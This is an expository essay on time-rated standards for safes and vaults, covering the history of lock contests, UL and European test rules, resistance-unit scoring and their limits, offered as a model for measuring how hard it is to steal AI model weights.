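# Time-rated physical security standards as a model for attacker work-factor requirements

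## What a time rating certifies

A time rating certifies that a barrier resisted a defined attack for a stated time, or reached a stated score based on time. Test laboratories and government agencies issue these ratings for safes, vault doors, containers for classified papers and burglar-resistant doors. For example, a TL-15 rating on an American safe means that testers with drills, hammers and punches failed to break into a safe of that model for 15 minutes. Insurers use the ratings to set their terms, and buyers use them to choose between products that look similar.

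The ratings start from the premise that no safe is burglar-proof. An organization with enough time, money, people, material and imagination can get past any barrier, according to the U.S. Army Test and Evaluation Command's *Physical Security Officer's Handbook*, a guide for the command's own security staff. A barrier does provide "a measurable minimum delay time", where delay is the time it adds between the start of an attack and its success. The handbook adds that skilled intruders shorten the delay, and that people occasionally get through by accident, which makes the delay harder to measure. So a number of minutes means little unless the buyer also knows what kind of attacker it applies to.

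### From lock contests to insurers' laboratories

Timed attacks began as advertising. A shopper in 1820 could judge a lock's looks but not its security, which shows only when somebody tries to defeat the lock. *The spectacle of security* (Churchill, 2015) describes how British makers of expensive locks addressed this problem by inviting people to attack their products. Joseph Bramah's firm kept a lock in its Piccadilly window and offered 200 guineas to anyone who could make a tool to pick it. A mechanic tried for a week in 1817 and failed. In 1824 a convict on the prison hulks at Portsmouth worked for several weeks on the "detector" lock of a rival firm, Chubb, and also failed.

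Both reputations suffered in 1851, during the Great Exhibition in London. Alfred Charles Hobbs, who represented an American lock-making firm, opened the Chubb lock in under half an hour. A witness cited by the design podcast 99% Invisible put the time at about 25 minutes. Hobbs then opened the Bramah lock in 51 hours, spread over 16 days. Under the terms summarized by the Linda Hall Library, he would work on the premises, bring whatever tools he liked, and leave the lock undamaged and in working order. In 1852 he opened a Chubb lock at an insurance company's office in ten minutes, according to Scientific American's *Hobbs and Chubb Again*.

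The fifty-one hours Hobbs spent on the Bramah lock made a poor time rating. Bramah's firm objected that only an experimenter could have such conditions, since Hobbs had the lock to himself and kept an instrument in the keyhole throughout. Other observers complained that the contests were too gentle, because the rules excluded force and burglars carried crowbars. The trade also couldn't agree on what counted as a fair specimen. When Chubb's foreman, John Goater, picked one of Hobbs's own locks in 1854, Hobbs replied that it was a cheap model for drawers and tills, with a fault he had already made public. Goater later picked a lock by Michael Parnell at the Crystal Palace. Parnell said somebody must have tampered with it, and he won the libel case that followed.

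Safe-makers began using drills and gunpowder in their contests in the late 1850s. At Burnley in 1860, George Price and the firm of Milner tested each other's safes. Gunpowder opened the Milner safe while Price's survived, but an obsolete Price model later blew apart and killed a spectator. In 1865 a gang broke into a jeweller's shop in Cornhill, in the City of London, and opened its Milner safe without touching the lock, by hammering metal wedges into the frame and wrenching the door open. Price examined 36 safe-breakings from about that time and found only two in which the thieves had picked the lock. Churchill argues that the contests had helped to cause this weakness by drawing makers' attention to locks and away from the steel around them. This is a historian's inference, but the Cornhill safe fits it well. Later tests carry the same risk, because makers have little commercial reason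 to defend against a method of attack that a test leaves out.

The last major contest, at the Paris Exhibition of 1867, set an American safe by Silas Herring against an English one by Samuel Chatwood. Both sides used wedges, drills and sledgehammers, and both safes gave way. The jury broke up without agreement amid allegations of corruption. The dispute went to the French courts, where an appeal court found for Chatwood on 27 December 1872, though the source for this is his own advertisement in the *Catalogue of the British Section*.

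Rival makers, then, could not supply a number that buyers would trust. Insurers had a better motive, since they paid for the burglaries. Underwriters' Laboratories (UL), the American laboratory that took up the task, began in fire insurance. According to UL's *Our History*, its founder, William Merrill, carried out his first test on 24 March 1894 with modest support from two regional organizations of fire underwriters. *A Symbol of Safety* (Brearley, 1923), a friendly account whose copyright UL held, traces UL's burglary work to the winter of 1920–21, when a wave of burglaries in Chicago led manufacturers and insurers to ask UL for standards. An association of burglary insurers promised lower rates for installations that UL reported on favourably. Manufacturers pledged their support in May 1921, the work formally opened in September, and by the end of the year manufacturers had submitted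 47 systems and devices.

UL could not hire real burglars, so it trained its engineers to attack the products. They learned how the products worked, equipped themselves with the best burglary tools, and attacked while an observer timed them. One engineer set off an alarm housing's gong 50 seconds into his first attempt and again during his second, but beat it on his third. A lock whose manufacturer wanted to bet on it was defeated in 90 seconds. Brearley distinguishes alarms, which have to be absolutely reliable, from barriers, which can never give absolute protection: "their value consists in the time required to defeat them". Time ratings are based on this idea, and by 1923 an institution, a staff and a discount supported it.

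According to the company history *Underwriters Laboratories Inc*, UL began to fund itself from the fees manufacturers paid for tests about 22 years after its founding, and direct support from the insurance industry ended. The maker of a safe therefore pays for the test attack on it. This need not corrupt the result, since insurers still have to believe the label, but it limits how many hours of attack anyone is likely to pay for.

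In 1920 the US standards bureau, now the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), did related work that did not lead to a label. It built a series of reinforced concrete vaults for the Federal Reserve Board and destroyed them with explosives, cutting torches and pneumatic drills. According to NIST (2016), the aim was to learn which thickness of concrete and which reinforcement gave the best resistance for the money. The results informed the design of the gold vault at the Federal Reserve Bank of New York.

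### The six parts of a timed test

Each of the nineteenth-century quarrels was about something the parties had not settled in advance. A modern standard settles the specimen, the team and what it knows, the permitted tools, how time is counted, the definition of success, and the label.

In a hypothetical test, a manufacturer sends a laboratory two steel cabinets from its ordinary production, with the drawings. Two testers study the drawings for a day. They may use hand tools and one electric drill, but no torch. The clock runs only while a tester is using a tool on the cabinet. The testers succeed if they open the door or cut a hole in it big enough for a hand. After 20 minutes on the clock they have done neither, so the laboratory lets the manufacturer label the model "20 minutes, hand tools and drill, door only".

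The testers attacked two cabinets, but the label goes on thousands. If the factory later switches to thinner steel, the label will be wrong, and nobody will be able to tell by looking. UL dealt with this problem early on for its fire-tested office safes. Brearley reports that at least once a year, UL secretly bought safes of each model on the open market and repeated the complete examination.

What the team knows may matter more than how strong it is. The testers in the example had the drawings for a day, while a burglar might have none, or might have worked at the factory. UL's early tests included both attacks by engineers who knew an alarm thoroughly and cruder attacks that imitated amateurs. A modern retest hints at how much this knowledge can affect the result. Mike Palmer Consultancy's *How safe*, a set of slides by a safe specialist, reproduces a letter about two safes certified under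 the European standard. On retesting, the grade III safe earned at most grade I, and the grade V safe at most grade II. The testers had not been able to study the design or plan their attacks, and the letter predicts still lower results for a team that could. The gap might come from better attacks or from specimens weaker than those that earned the certificates, and the grades alone cannot show which.

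A time rating applies only to attacks with the listed tools. The invented test did not include a cutting torch, so its 20 minutes do not apply to a burglar who has one. The list also depends on a guess that thieves will not carry certain equipment or will not risk the noise. The lock contests relied on such a guess when they excluded force, and the Cornhill gang showed that it was wrong.

An attack has pauses, so many standards count only net working time, which is the time a tool is at work on the barrier. Safe and Vault Store's *Burglary Ratings*, a dealer's guide, states that "when the tool comes off the safe the clock stops". Suppose the two testers drill for 8 minutes, spend 12 changing a broken bit, and then pry for 12. The net working time is 20 minutes, but the wall-clock time is 32. If both had a tool in use throughout the 20 minutes, they also spent 40 man-minutes, a man-minute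 being one person working for one minute. Wall-clock time is what matters to a guard on the way to the building. Net working time is a conservative estimate of it, since a real attack by the same people cannot take less time than their tools are in use.

A test must define a successful attack by what the owner stands to lose. A hole big enough for a hand lets a thief take watches from a cabinet, but not a bronze statue. Secrets can be stolen without removing anything. According to the Army handbook, information on film or magnetic tape is normally as useful to a spy's employer as the original document. For a cabinet of secret papers, success might therefore mean photographing them in a few minutes and leaving no visible damage, which a test that counts only holes and open doors would miss.

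The laboratory then condenses all of this into a label. UL's standard for burglary-resistant safes (UL, 2009) distinguishes class TL-15, where testers attack the door and front face, from class TL-15X6, where they attack the door and body. Both classes have the same number of minutes, but a buyer who puts a TL-15 safe against a thin partition wall has no rating for the side that a burglar in the next room would reach. People who use the ratings soon leave out such details. JCK, a trade magazine for jewellers, explains the number as the minutes that a safe will withstand a series of attacks.

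A 20-minute rating establishes that every attack the testers tried takes longer than 20 minutes. The owner would like to know the time of the fastest attack that the permitted people could make with the permitted tools, which may be much shorter because the testers try only a few of the possible attacks. A cabinet can therefore pass a fair 20-minute test and still have a 5-minute weakness that nobody thought of. Safe and Vault Store says that there are over fifty possible attacks on a safe and that testers usually try two or three, which they choose with a great deal of knowledge of the product. If they choose well, the test includes the attacks that matter. A successful attack proves that the barrier can fail within the measured time, but how much a failed attack shows about the barrier's strength depends on the testers' skill.

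### Work factor

The wider idea behind these tests is the work factor: the effort an attacker must spend to defeat a protection, whether in time, people, skill, equipment or money. Delay and work factor can change separately. If a job takes 40 man-minutes and can be shared evenly, two people finish it in 20 minutes and four may finish it in 10, though the total labour is the same. A better drill costs more money but saves time. A time rating measures the time for a fixed set of people and tools, so it covers only one of the combinations an attacker could choose.

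Delays can also add up, which is why the Army handbook recommends placing one barrier behind another. If a fence takes 2 minutes to defeat, a door 3 and a safe 20, the total delay is 25 minutes. This total holds only if the intruder has to defeat each barrier separately, and one stolen set of keys can eliminate all three delays.

Cryptography has a much cleaner measure, security strength, which NIST's glossary defines as a number associated with the amount of work, counted in operations, that it takes to break an algorithm or system. Security strength is measured in bits, and each extra bit doubles the work, so a 112-bit system takes about four billion times as many operations to break as an 80-bit one. The figure comes from mathematical analysis of the best known attacks, not from timed laboratory attacks. Most of computer security has nothing comparable. In their 1975 design principles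 for secure computer systems, Jerome Saltzer and Michael Schroeder listed work factor among the ideas from physical security that apply only imperfectly to computers.

The gap matters to companies that develop advanced AI because their most valuable property is a file of model weights, the numbers that make up a trained model and that training sets at great expense. Anyone who copies the weights can run the model on suitable hardware without the developer's permission or safeguards. Copying leaves the original in place, so the developer may not notice the theft. AI labs' security rules mostly list controls, such as encryption, access limits and guarded buildings, or name a class of attacker to keep out, as schemes of AI security levels do. They seldom include a measured resistance, meaning the number of hours that a team of a given size, with given tools and knowledge of the system, tried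 and failed to copy the weights.

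## UL tests of safes and vault doors

UL 687, the American standard for safes, grew out of the laboratory work that began in 1921. ULSE, UL's standards-writing arm, publishes the current text, *Standard for Burglary-Resistant Safes* (2011), which sorts combination-locked safes into ten classes. Testers attack only the door and front face in four classes, but may attack the door and the whole body in the other six, whose names end in X6 for the six sides of the safe. In the class names, TL means testers use tools, TRTL adds cutting torches, and TXTL adds explosives. The number after these letters is the net working time in minutes.

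| Class | Net minutes | What the testers may use | Faces attacked | Hole that counts as entry |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TL-15 | 15 | Hand tools, picks, portable electric tools, grinding points, carbide drills, pressure devices | Door and front | 6 sq in |
| TL-30 | 30 | The TL-15 tools, abrasive cutting wheels, power saws | Door and front | 6 sq in |
| TRTL-30 | 30 | Tools and torches | Door and front | 2 to 6 sq in |
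| TL-15X6 | 15 | Tools | All six | 2 to 6 sq in |
| TL-30X6 | 30 | The TL-30 tools | All six | 6 sq in |
| TRTL-15X6 | 15 | Tools and torches | All six | 2 to 6 sq in |
| TRTL-30X6 | 30 | Tools and torches | All six | 2 to 6 sq in |
| TRTL-60X6 | 60 | Tools and torches | All six | 2 to 6 sq in |
| TXTL-60X6 | 60 | Tools, torches and explosives | All six | 2 to 6 sq in |

The 6-square-inch figure and the tool lists for the TL classes come from *What Level of Protection Is Right for You?*, a guide by the safe maker American Security. Safe and Vault Store gives a range of 2 to 6 square inches for UL's safe tests as a whole. Opening the door also counts as entry. The tenth class, Deposit Safe, is also tool-resistant but has no number of minutes in its name.

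The six-square-inch hole, if round, is about 2¾ inches across, and American Security's *A TL Rated Safe Guide* says most people would struggle to get a hand through it. The two-square-inch hole is about 1.6 inches across. The explosive in the top class is 8 ounces of nitroglycerin, according to Safe and Vault Store.

JCK lists the ten classes in increasing order of protection, with TRTL-30 below TL-15X6. That order makes sense for a safe that stands in the open, but TRTL-30 should rank higher for a safe set in thick concrete with only its door exposed, because its door withstood a test that included torches and lasted twice as long. No single ranking suits every installation, since the classes differ in time, tools and faces tested. TL-15 and TL-30 differ in tools as well as time, because only the TL-30 testers have power saws.

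Insurers nonetheless need a single scale, and they assign dollar values to its ratings. Safe and Vault Store's rough guide, based on its conversations with underwriters, suggests contents worth up to $100,000 for a TL-15 safe without a burglar alarm and $200,000 with one. For a TRTL-30X6 safe, the figures are upwards of $500,000 and $1 million. Outdoor Life's *How to Choose a Gun Safe* puts the price of a TRTL-30X6 safe at $10,000 to $25,000.

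### Vault doors and home safes

A vault is a room, so its standard allows a much bigger hole than the standards for safes do. ULSE's *Burglary Resistant Vault Doors and Modular Panels* (2004), or UL 608, covers doors and the prefabricated panels that make up a vault's walls, floor and ceiling. The testers use mechanical tools, electric tools and cutting torches in any combination. The net working time is 15 minutes for Class M, 30 minutes for Class 1, one hour for Class 2 and two hours for Class 3. The standard excludes explosives and the thermal lance, an oxygen-fed burning steel pipe that cuts through steel and concrete.

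*Pharmaceutical Vault Doors*, a page by the vault maker Vault Structures, describes the attackers as a team of three who try to make an opening of 96 square inches, enough for a person to get through. A Class M panel and a TL-15 safe therefore have the same rated time but very different tests. The panel faces one more attacker, and torches as well, but the hole that defeats it is 16 times as large. A Class M panel could pass its test even if the attackers made a hole big enough for a thief to pull out a tray of rings. The US government still relies on the class. GSA's purchasing specification *Modular Vault Systems* requires Class M and accepts the UL label or test report as proof.

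Most products sold as gun safes are residential security containers, which come under a third standard, UL 1037. Until 2016, the standard had only one test for them, a five-minute attack with common hand tools. UL Solutions' *Residential Security Container Standard Revised* (2017) describes how UL and the industry kept that test as Level I and added two harder ones. Intertek, a rival test laboratory, reproduced the clauses in its *Standards Update Notice* (2019) to customers.

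At Level I, one operator who knows the container's construction has five minutes to open the door or make a hole 4 inches across in any surface. Hammers may weigh no more than 3 pounds, hand tools may be no longer than 18 inches, and the only power tool allowed is a drill with bits up to a quarter inch. The test therefore doesn't cover a burglar with a three-foot crowbar or a cordless grinder, which fits Outdoor Life's remark that cheap tools will cut open most safes from big-box stores.

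At Levels II and III, two experienced operators work under a test director for 10 minutes of net working time. At Level II, they attack the door or front face with picks, half-inch drills, grinding points and pressure devices, and must make a hole of 6 square inches. At Level III, they can also use cutting wheels and power saws and attack the body, and the hole need only be 2 square inches. Portable containers must also survive drops from one metre onto concrete.

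These standards are hard to compare, and whether a Level III or a TL-15 safe is better depends on where a thief would cut. Level III is stricter in some respects, since testers may saw at any side and need only make a hole a third of the size. TL-15 requires the door to resist for five more minutes and has much stricter requirements for the body.

None of the three standards is new. The fifteenth edition of UL 687, listed in a sales catalogue as Underwriters Laboratories' *Burglary-Resistant Safes* (2011), is still current, and its February 2020 revision changed only the title page to record a renewed approval. UL 608 is in its seventh edition, UL (2004), with a similar renewal in 2022. UL 1037 is in its sixth, and UL Solutions' service page, *Anti-theft Device Testing and Certification*, still lists the three levels of 2016. The catalogues show no revisions from 2025 or 2026, and none of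 the three standards is on UL's *What's New* list. The rules for test attacks on vault doors are therefore more than twenty years old, but testers can use current tools, such as newer saws.

### One test, from drawings to verdict

Before a test, UL's two testers receive the manufacturer's drawings and engineering specifications and have around 20 minutes to make a plan, according to American Security's *UL Rated Safes*. Safe and Vault Store adds that they can take a safe apart beforehand to see how it works. The testers succeed by cutting a hole of the required size, working the lock mechanism so that the door opens, or cutting enough bolts to pry the door open.

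The drawings matter because much of a safe's protection is hidden. *Safecracking for the computer scientist* (Blaze, 2004) describes this protection from a computer security perspective. Behind the outer steel, parts such as the lock may be covered by hardplate, a layer that resists drilling. There may also be relockers, devices that block the bolts when an attack triggers them. One kind is triggered when a drill breaks a sheet of tempered glass. An informed attacker can predict where the relockers are on a mass-produced safe and avoid them, so Blaze thinks most of them chiefly stop novices. Some expensive safes have relockers at random positions in each unit, so drawings of the model are less useful and even an expert has to choose a slower route through more hardplate.

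The testers then carry out the two or three attacks they have chosen. American Security notes that a five-minute test can easily take ten minutes or longer, because pauses to change tools don't count toward the test time.

The test clock stops while testers change tools, so forcing an attacker to change tools delays a burglar without improving the rating. American Security builds its walls from layers of steel and filler so that an attacker must keep switching tools, but the layers improve the rating only to the extent that they are slow to cut. A manufacturer who cared only about the label would have no reason to make attackers switch.

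If the safe holds out for the full net time, the manufacturer may put the class on the model.

### How 15 net minutes become an hour

The time a burglary takes depends on net working time and on everything that happens around it. If *n* is the net working time, *p* the minutes of pause for each minute of tool use, and *s* the time for setting up and other interruptions, the elapsed time is

*T* = *s* + *n*(1 + *p*).

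Suppose UL's testers would have broken into a TL-15 safe just after the 15 minutes were up. American Security's remark about a five-minute test taking ten minutes suggests that *p* is about 1, so the testers would need about 30 minutes of clock time, not counting preparation.

Now two burglars try the same attack in a closed shop. They have no drawings, and they spend 10 minutes drilling a hole that misses the lock. They take 10 minutes to bring in their tools and find a power socket, and they stop for a total of 5 minutes to listen for people outside. So *n* is 25, *s* is 15, and the burglary takes 15 + 25 × 2 = 65 minutes. The 15 minutes come from the class, and the value of *p* comes from a manufacturer's rough remark. The other figures are assumptions, and different assumptions could give 40 minutes or two hours.

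Other estimates are similar. Unnamed security experts cited by JCK say that a typical burglar could need three or four times the rated time, or 45 to 60 minutes for a TL-15 safe. Safe and Vault Store reports that its technicians often need one to eight hours to open customers' safes. Neither figure was measured in actual burglaries. The technicians probably also work more gently than a thief would, since many customers will want to use the safe again.

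The extra time disappears if a burglar has a better attack than the testers had. Suppose a former factory employee knows a weak point, and attacking it takes 5 minutes of setup and 4 minutes of net working time. With the same pauses, the burglary takes 5 + 4 × 2 = 13 minutes, which is less than the time on the label.

Blaze concludes that the rated minutes are not a lower bound on the attacker's effort, since newer tools may be much faster, or a useful upper bound, since a burglar will rarely have the testers' working conditions. Blaze describes the ratings as guidelines, useful mainly for comparing safes. This seems right, though the comparison works only between safes tested with the same tools on the same sides.

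### Limits of the label

For the body of a TL-15 or TL-30 safe, UL 687 mainly specifies construction. The walls must be equivalent to at least one inch of open-hearth steel, an ordinary structural steel, with a minimum tensile strength of 50,000 pounds per square inch and joints as strong as a continuous quarter-inch weld. American Security also describes a five-minute attack on the body with the TL-30 tools, to check that the body takes at least as much time and effort to penetrate as an inch of steel. That check presumably matters most for composite walls, since the thickness of a plain steel wall can be measured directly. A TL-30 safe may therefore have 30 minutes of tested resistance at the front and only 5 at the back.

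The rules also depend on how the owner has the safe installed. A safe in these classes must weigh at least 750 pounds or come with instructions for anchoring it. If the owner doesn't anchor a lighter safe, thieves can take it away and open it without hurrying, so the rated time hardly matters. UL 687 also lets manufacturers mark some solid-metal TL-15 and TL-30 safes so that an installer can cut an opening in the body for a deposit chute.

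The lock is certified separately. According to American Security, safes in the TL classes must have a Group 2M, 1 or 1R combination lock or a Type 1 electronic lock. The groups measure resistance to manipulation, which means working out the combination by turning the dial and observing how the lock responds. Blaze reports that Group 1 locks should resist an expert for at least 20 hours and Group 2M locks for up to two hours. Plain Group 2 locks, which were on the vast majority of commercial safes in 2004, should resist only non-experts. Manipulation leaves little or no trace, and an attacker can spread it over several visits. A burglar who has the skill, or who has watched the owner dial the combination, can open the safe without breaking through the steel.

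Blaze calculates that a Group 2 combination lock can have far fewer distinct combinations than the standard appears to require. The standard calls for at least a million, which a three-number combination on a 100-mark dial provides. But it also lets the lock accept a number that is off by up to 1.25 marks either way, so the dial may have only 40 distinct positions, which give 40³, or 64,000, combinations. On many locks about a fifth of the dial is unusable for the last number, which reduces the total to 51,200. If the owner also follows a typical manufacturer's advice on choosing a good combination, 22,330 remain. A motor that turns the dial can try all the combinations of most three-number locks overnight or over a weekend. Electronic locks have different problems, which Blaze treats as a matter of software security, and researchers have opened certified models without drilling.

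A UL rating doesn't show how narrowly a door passed. A door that would have given way after 16 minutes and one that would have lasted 29 can both be rated TL-15. The European standard for safes has finer steps because it gives a score in resistance units, but an American buyer sees only the class. Sellers add their own descriptions, which can differ. Security Safe Store's *Burglary Rating Classification* describes TL-15 as "limited" protection and TL-30 as "moderate", while American Security's guide uses "maximum door protection" for both.

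Each label is based on tests of very few specimens, which is weak statistical evidence. UL 1037 requires three containers for the drop test, but its attack clauses refer to a single container, which may undergo several separate attacks. If 63% of a factory's output were too weak to pass, three specimens picked at random would still all pass about one time in twenty. A single specimen would pass that often even if 95% of the output were too weak. This calculation is too pessimistic, because steel plates from one production line vary much less than that, and Blaze notes that the materials have well-understood physical properties. The bigger risks are a later change at the factory and a poor choice of attack. Testing more specimens would make up for a poor choice only if the testers used them to try more attacks.

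UL retests products to account for changes. Under a programme from the 1990s that JCK describes, it reviews every listed security product every seven years to check that buyers still get the product that passed and that manufacturers keep up with better burglary tools. It can also withdraw a label before the next review. In July 2000 UL warned insurers and jewellers that two TRTL-15X6 safes with the nameplates of Soltam, a manufacturer in Haifa, might not give the expected protection, and it suspended the company's use of the label on them. By then jewellers may already have been keeping stock in such safes, on insurance terms that assumed the full 15 minutes.

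## European resistance units for safes and strongrooms

European safes have a grade from 0 to X, rather than a class with a number of minutes as American safes do. The grades come from EN 1143-1, the European Committee for Standardization (CEN) standard for safes, cash-machine safes, strongrooms and strongroom doors. Testers choose tools from a long list, and a formula converts each attack into a score in resistance units (RU). The score depends on how long the testers used the tools, how conspicuous the tools were and how hard it would be for a burglar to obtain and use them.

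Malaysia adopted the 2012 edition with small changes, and Department of Standards Malaysia's *Secure storage units* (2014) reproduces the full text. CEN replaced the 2012 edition in 2019. BSI's *Secure storage units* (2019), the British version of the newer edition, lists the changes. The main ones are a second set of attack tools and revised explosive tests, and the list includes no change to the scoring formula.

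### How an attack becomes a score

For each attack, the laboratory calculates

*V* = (*t* × *c*) + *B*,

where *V* is the score in RU, *t* is the total minutes of tool use, *c* is the highest coefficient of any tool used, and *B* is the sum of the tools' basic values.

The coefficient, in RU per minute, represents noise, smoke, fumes and other effects that make someone more likely to notice the burglary. It is 5 for small hand tools and rises in steps to 15 for the heaviest tools that testers may use on a safe. On strongrooms they may also use industrial machines with a coefficient of 35. The steps are so coarse that a hammer with a head of up to 1.5 kg has the same coefficient as a screwdriver, although a neighbour is much more likely to hear the hammer.

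The basic value represents how hard a tool is to obtain, carry to the site and operate, including the knowledge required. It is 0 RU for pliers or a small hand saw, 1 for a hook or a piece of wire, and 5 for a crowbar up to 75 cm long. A large electric disc cutter has a basic value of 35, and its disc adds 5. An industrial wall saw has a basic value of 245. Testers may also build small tools that are not sold commercially, each with a basic value of 18 or 28.

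One RU is the resistance from one minute's use of a tool with a coefficient of 1 and a basic value of 0. The list contains no such tool, so even a minute with a screwdriver counts as 5 RU.

The standard, like UL's, is based on net working time. For two-handed hammers, testers instead count each blow as one to four seconds and may strike no more than 250 blows in one attack. The time it takes to pull out a jammed drill bit counts, but a break to let smoke clear does not. A maker who builds smoke-producing material into the walls therefore gets no credit for how long the smoke would delay a burglar.

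EN 1143-1 gives makers some credit for walls that force an attacker to change tools, while UL's timed test does not. The time spent changing tools is still not counted, but each additional tool adds its basic value to the total. ESSA's *Classification concepts in Burglary Standardization* (2020), a comparison of more than 50 standards by the European Security Systems Association, points out that a rating based only on time does not distinguish an attack that needs one cutting disc from one that needs several. ESSA takes part in writing European standards and prefers their approach, but the text of EN 1143-1 supports its claim on this point.

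The rule about the highest coefficient can make a mostly quiet attack score as if it were loud throughout. Suppose testers work for 10 minutes with hand tools and finish with 2 minutes of the disc cutter. A burglar who worked this way would make a lot of noise for only those 2 minutes, but all 12 minutes count at the disc cutter's rate of 10, so the score is 12 × 10 + 40 = 160 RU. If each tool had its own rate, the score would be 10 × 5 + 2 × 10 + 40 = 110 RU.

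### What a grade means in minutes

A safe needs two scores for its grade, one for partial access and one for complete access. Partial access means a hole that a rigid block about 12.5 cm across can pass through, which is roughly enough for an arm. Its area is about 19 square inches, three times the 6 square inches in UL's TL-15 test. Complete access means a hole for a block 35 cm across, or a door open to a width of at least 30 cm. The table gives the minimum scores from the 2012 edition. Its last two columns convert the complete-access score into minutes for two sets of tools.

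| Grade | Partial access (RU) | Complete access (RU) | Minutes with hand tools | Minutes with a disc cutter |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 30 | 30 | 6 | 0 |
| I | 30 | 50 | 10 | 1 |
| II | 50 | 80 | 16 | 4 |
| III | 80 | 120 | 24 | 8 |
| IV | 120 | 180 | 36 | 14 |
| V | 180 | 270 | 54 | 23 |
| VI | 270 | 400 | 80 | 36 |
| VII | 400 | 600 | 120 | 56 |
| VIII | 550 | 825 | 165 | 78.5 |
| IX | 700 | 1,050 | 210 | 101 |
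| X | 900 | 1,350 | 270 | 131 |

A safe receives the lower of the grades its two scores earn, so one that reaches 150 RU for complete access but only 70 RU for partial access is Grade II. Strongrooms use the same scale but need only the complete-access score. They have three further grades, up to Grade XIII, which requires 4,500 RU.

Rearranging the formula gives the time in minutes, *t* = (*V* − *B*) / *c*, so the time a grade represents depends on the burglar's tools. Grade III requires 120 RU for complete access. Hand tools with a coefficient of 5 and a basic value of 0 take 120 / 5 = 24 minutes. The disc cutter's basic values account for 40 of the 120 RU before cutting starts, and the other 80 RU take 8 minutes at 10 RU per minute. For a Grade 0 safe, the disc cutter's basic values alone exceed the required 30 RU, so the grade guarantees no time against that tool.

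The gap between 24 and 8 minutes has two causes. The disc cutter is louder, so each minute counts for twice as many RU. It's also harder to obtain and carry, which adds 40 RU for the burglar's effort before arriving. That effort is part of the work factor because it may put off people who don't own such tools or can't use them. But it doesn't delay the burglar at the safe, so the 40 RU give a guard no extra time to get there.

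For the heaviest equipment, the basic values alone can exceed the resistance a grade requires. A wall saw and its disc have basic values of 245 and 70, or 315 RU together, while a Grade V strongroom needs only 270. Under the formula, a strongroom would earn Grade V even if the saw went through its wall in a few seconds. Real walls take longer, but readers can't tell from the grade how much longer. A Grade XIII strongroom must resist the same saw for (4,500 − 315) / 35, or about 120 minutes.

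EN 1143-1 uses the same coefficients wherever a safe is installed, but the protection that the extra RU for loud tools represent depends on who might hear the attack. A burglar may well avoid using a disc cutter in a jeweller's shop below occupied flats, so the noise is a real obstacle there. In a warehouse on an empty industrial estate, a burglar can cut all night, and the extra RU overstate the safe's resistance.

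ESSA considers this the most realistic of the five approaches it compares, because it takes account of the tools a burglar would probably use. It criticizes pure time ratings for not showing differences between tools. UL has two levels for cash-machine safes, both rated at 15 minutes, and ESSA estimates that the upper level is at least four times as secure because its testers have better tools. The European score includes such differences, but a buyer can't see them in the grade. ESSA accepts that customers need an explanation to understand how secure a graded safe is.

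ESSA also concedes that the values for each tool are subjective compromises that need checking every few years. Changing them can change a safe's grade. If a committee decided that disc cutters had become so common that their basic value should fall from 35 to 15, an 8-minute attack would score 8 × 10 + 20 = 100 RU instead of 120, and an unchanged safe that had only just earned Grade III would drop to Grade II.

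### The search for the lowest score

A test team has a leader who plans and directs the attacks, operatives who carry them out, and a timekeeper. The manufacturer must supply drawings that show cross sections and the positions of locks, bolts, relockers and any specially protected areas. The team studies the drawings and the safe, and may try exploratory attacks first. Unlike UL's procedure, the standard sets no limit on planning time.

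The team must then use the tools and attacks that it thinks will give the lowest score. The minimum is one attack for partial access and one for complete access, so a safe can earn its grade after only two full attacks. The team adds more if some area looks weaker, such as around an existing hole. It can abandon an attack once the score passes that of an earlier one, and the abandoned attack still counts towards the minimum.

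The lowest score may not belong to the fastest attack. Suppose a safe can be opened in three ways:

- 26 minutes with hand tools, for 26 × 5 = 130 RU
- 9 minutes with a disc cutter, for 9 × 10 + 40 = 130 RU
- 5 minutes with a heavy drill on a rig, for 5 × 15 + 63 = 138 RU

The safe is Grade III because its lowest score is 130. Once a team has reached 130 RU with the disc cutter, it has no reason to finish the drill attack, because the drill result cannot lower the grade. But a guard would most need to know about the drill attack. The minutes behind each score are in the test record but not on the label, so an owner who wants to plan a response would have to ask the laboratory for them.

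Other rules make the test harder on the safe than a burglary would be. The specimen must include any optional feature that could weaken it, and the laboratory removes or disables features that could strengthen it, such as time locks. Testers may topple a free-standing safe to reach the side they want, but they must count the time this takes.

But some rules make the test less severe than a real attack could be. Only two people may work on the safe at once, and they may not run two electric tools, two torches, or a torch and an electric tool at the same time. They also can't alter ordinary tools, for example by lengthening a lever. Laboratories therefore have not scored an attack in which two burglars cut into a safe from opposite sides, each with a disc cutter.

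The standard also bans picking the lock or manipulating it without damage. As with UL, the lock is certified separately, here under the European lock standard EN 1300. Safes up to Grade III need one certified lock, and safes from Grade IV up need two.

Thieves may also take the whole safe, so a free-standing safe that weighs less than 1,000 kg must have an anchoring hole. Its anchoring must withstand a pull of 50 kilonewtons (about the weight of five tonnes) up to Grade III and 100 kilonewtons from Grade IV. UL asks only for anchoring instructions.

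The introduction to the standard says real burglaries are likely to take considerably longer than tests, depending on the criminal, the site and the available tools. ESSA explains that laboratory staff attack safes regularly, have the drawings, and get several tries. It believes laboratories are usually several times faster than burglars. Neither source supports this with timings from real burglaries.

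### Whether two laboratories would agree

The introduction also states that both the results and their reproducibility in another laboratory depend on the test team's skill. The 2012 edition adds that machine tests are under development and may come with the next revision, and the 2019 edition repeats this statement. Machines would make results easier to reproduce, but ESSA objects that they can't adapt their attack to the product as a skilled burglar does. It cites an automated drilling test for lock cylinders, which a cylinder can pass even if it can be drilled by hand.

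An unskilled team will tend to grade a safe too high, because it misses the easiest attack. Manufacturers choose the laboratory and have a commercial reason to prefer a lenient one. According to Mike Palmer Consultancy, the standard's arrival in 1997 led safe-makers to compete to build the cheapest safe that would pass.

In the retest, a Grade III safe lost at least two grades and a Grade V safe lost at least three, which gives some idea of the possible error. On at least one of the two kinds of access, the Grade III safe must have scored at least a third less than its certificate required, and the Grade V safe must have scored less than half the required score. But the retest covered only two safes, and the groups that ordered it, including ESSA and its associated certification board, ECB·S, were rivals of the body that had certified the safes. These groups had a reason to pick safes they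 expected to do badly, so the result shows that large errors happen but not how often.

British insurers still took it seriously. According to the consultancy's slides, Aviva told its surveyors to mark down safes tested by laboratories outside the European Fire and Security Group (EFSG), a network of certification bodies. Safes of Grade II and above lost two grades, and Grades 0 and I lost one. Other insurers followed. The Association of Insurance Surveyors suggested cutting one or two grades or giving no rating at all, and later began to approve individual safes after examining their certificates. EFSG's members recognize each other's certificates and, according to EFSG (2022), inspect the factory before certification and periodically afterwards.

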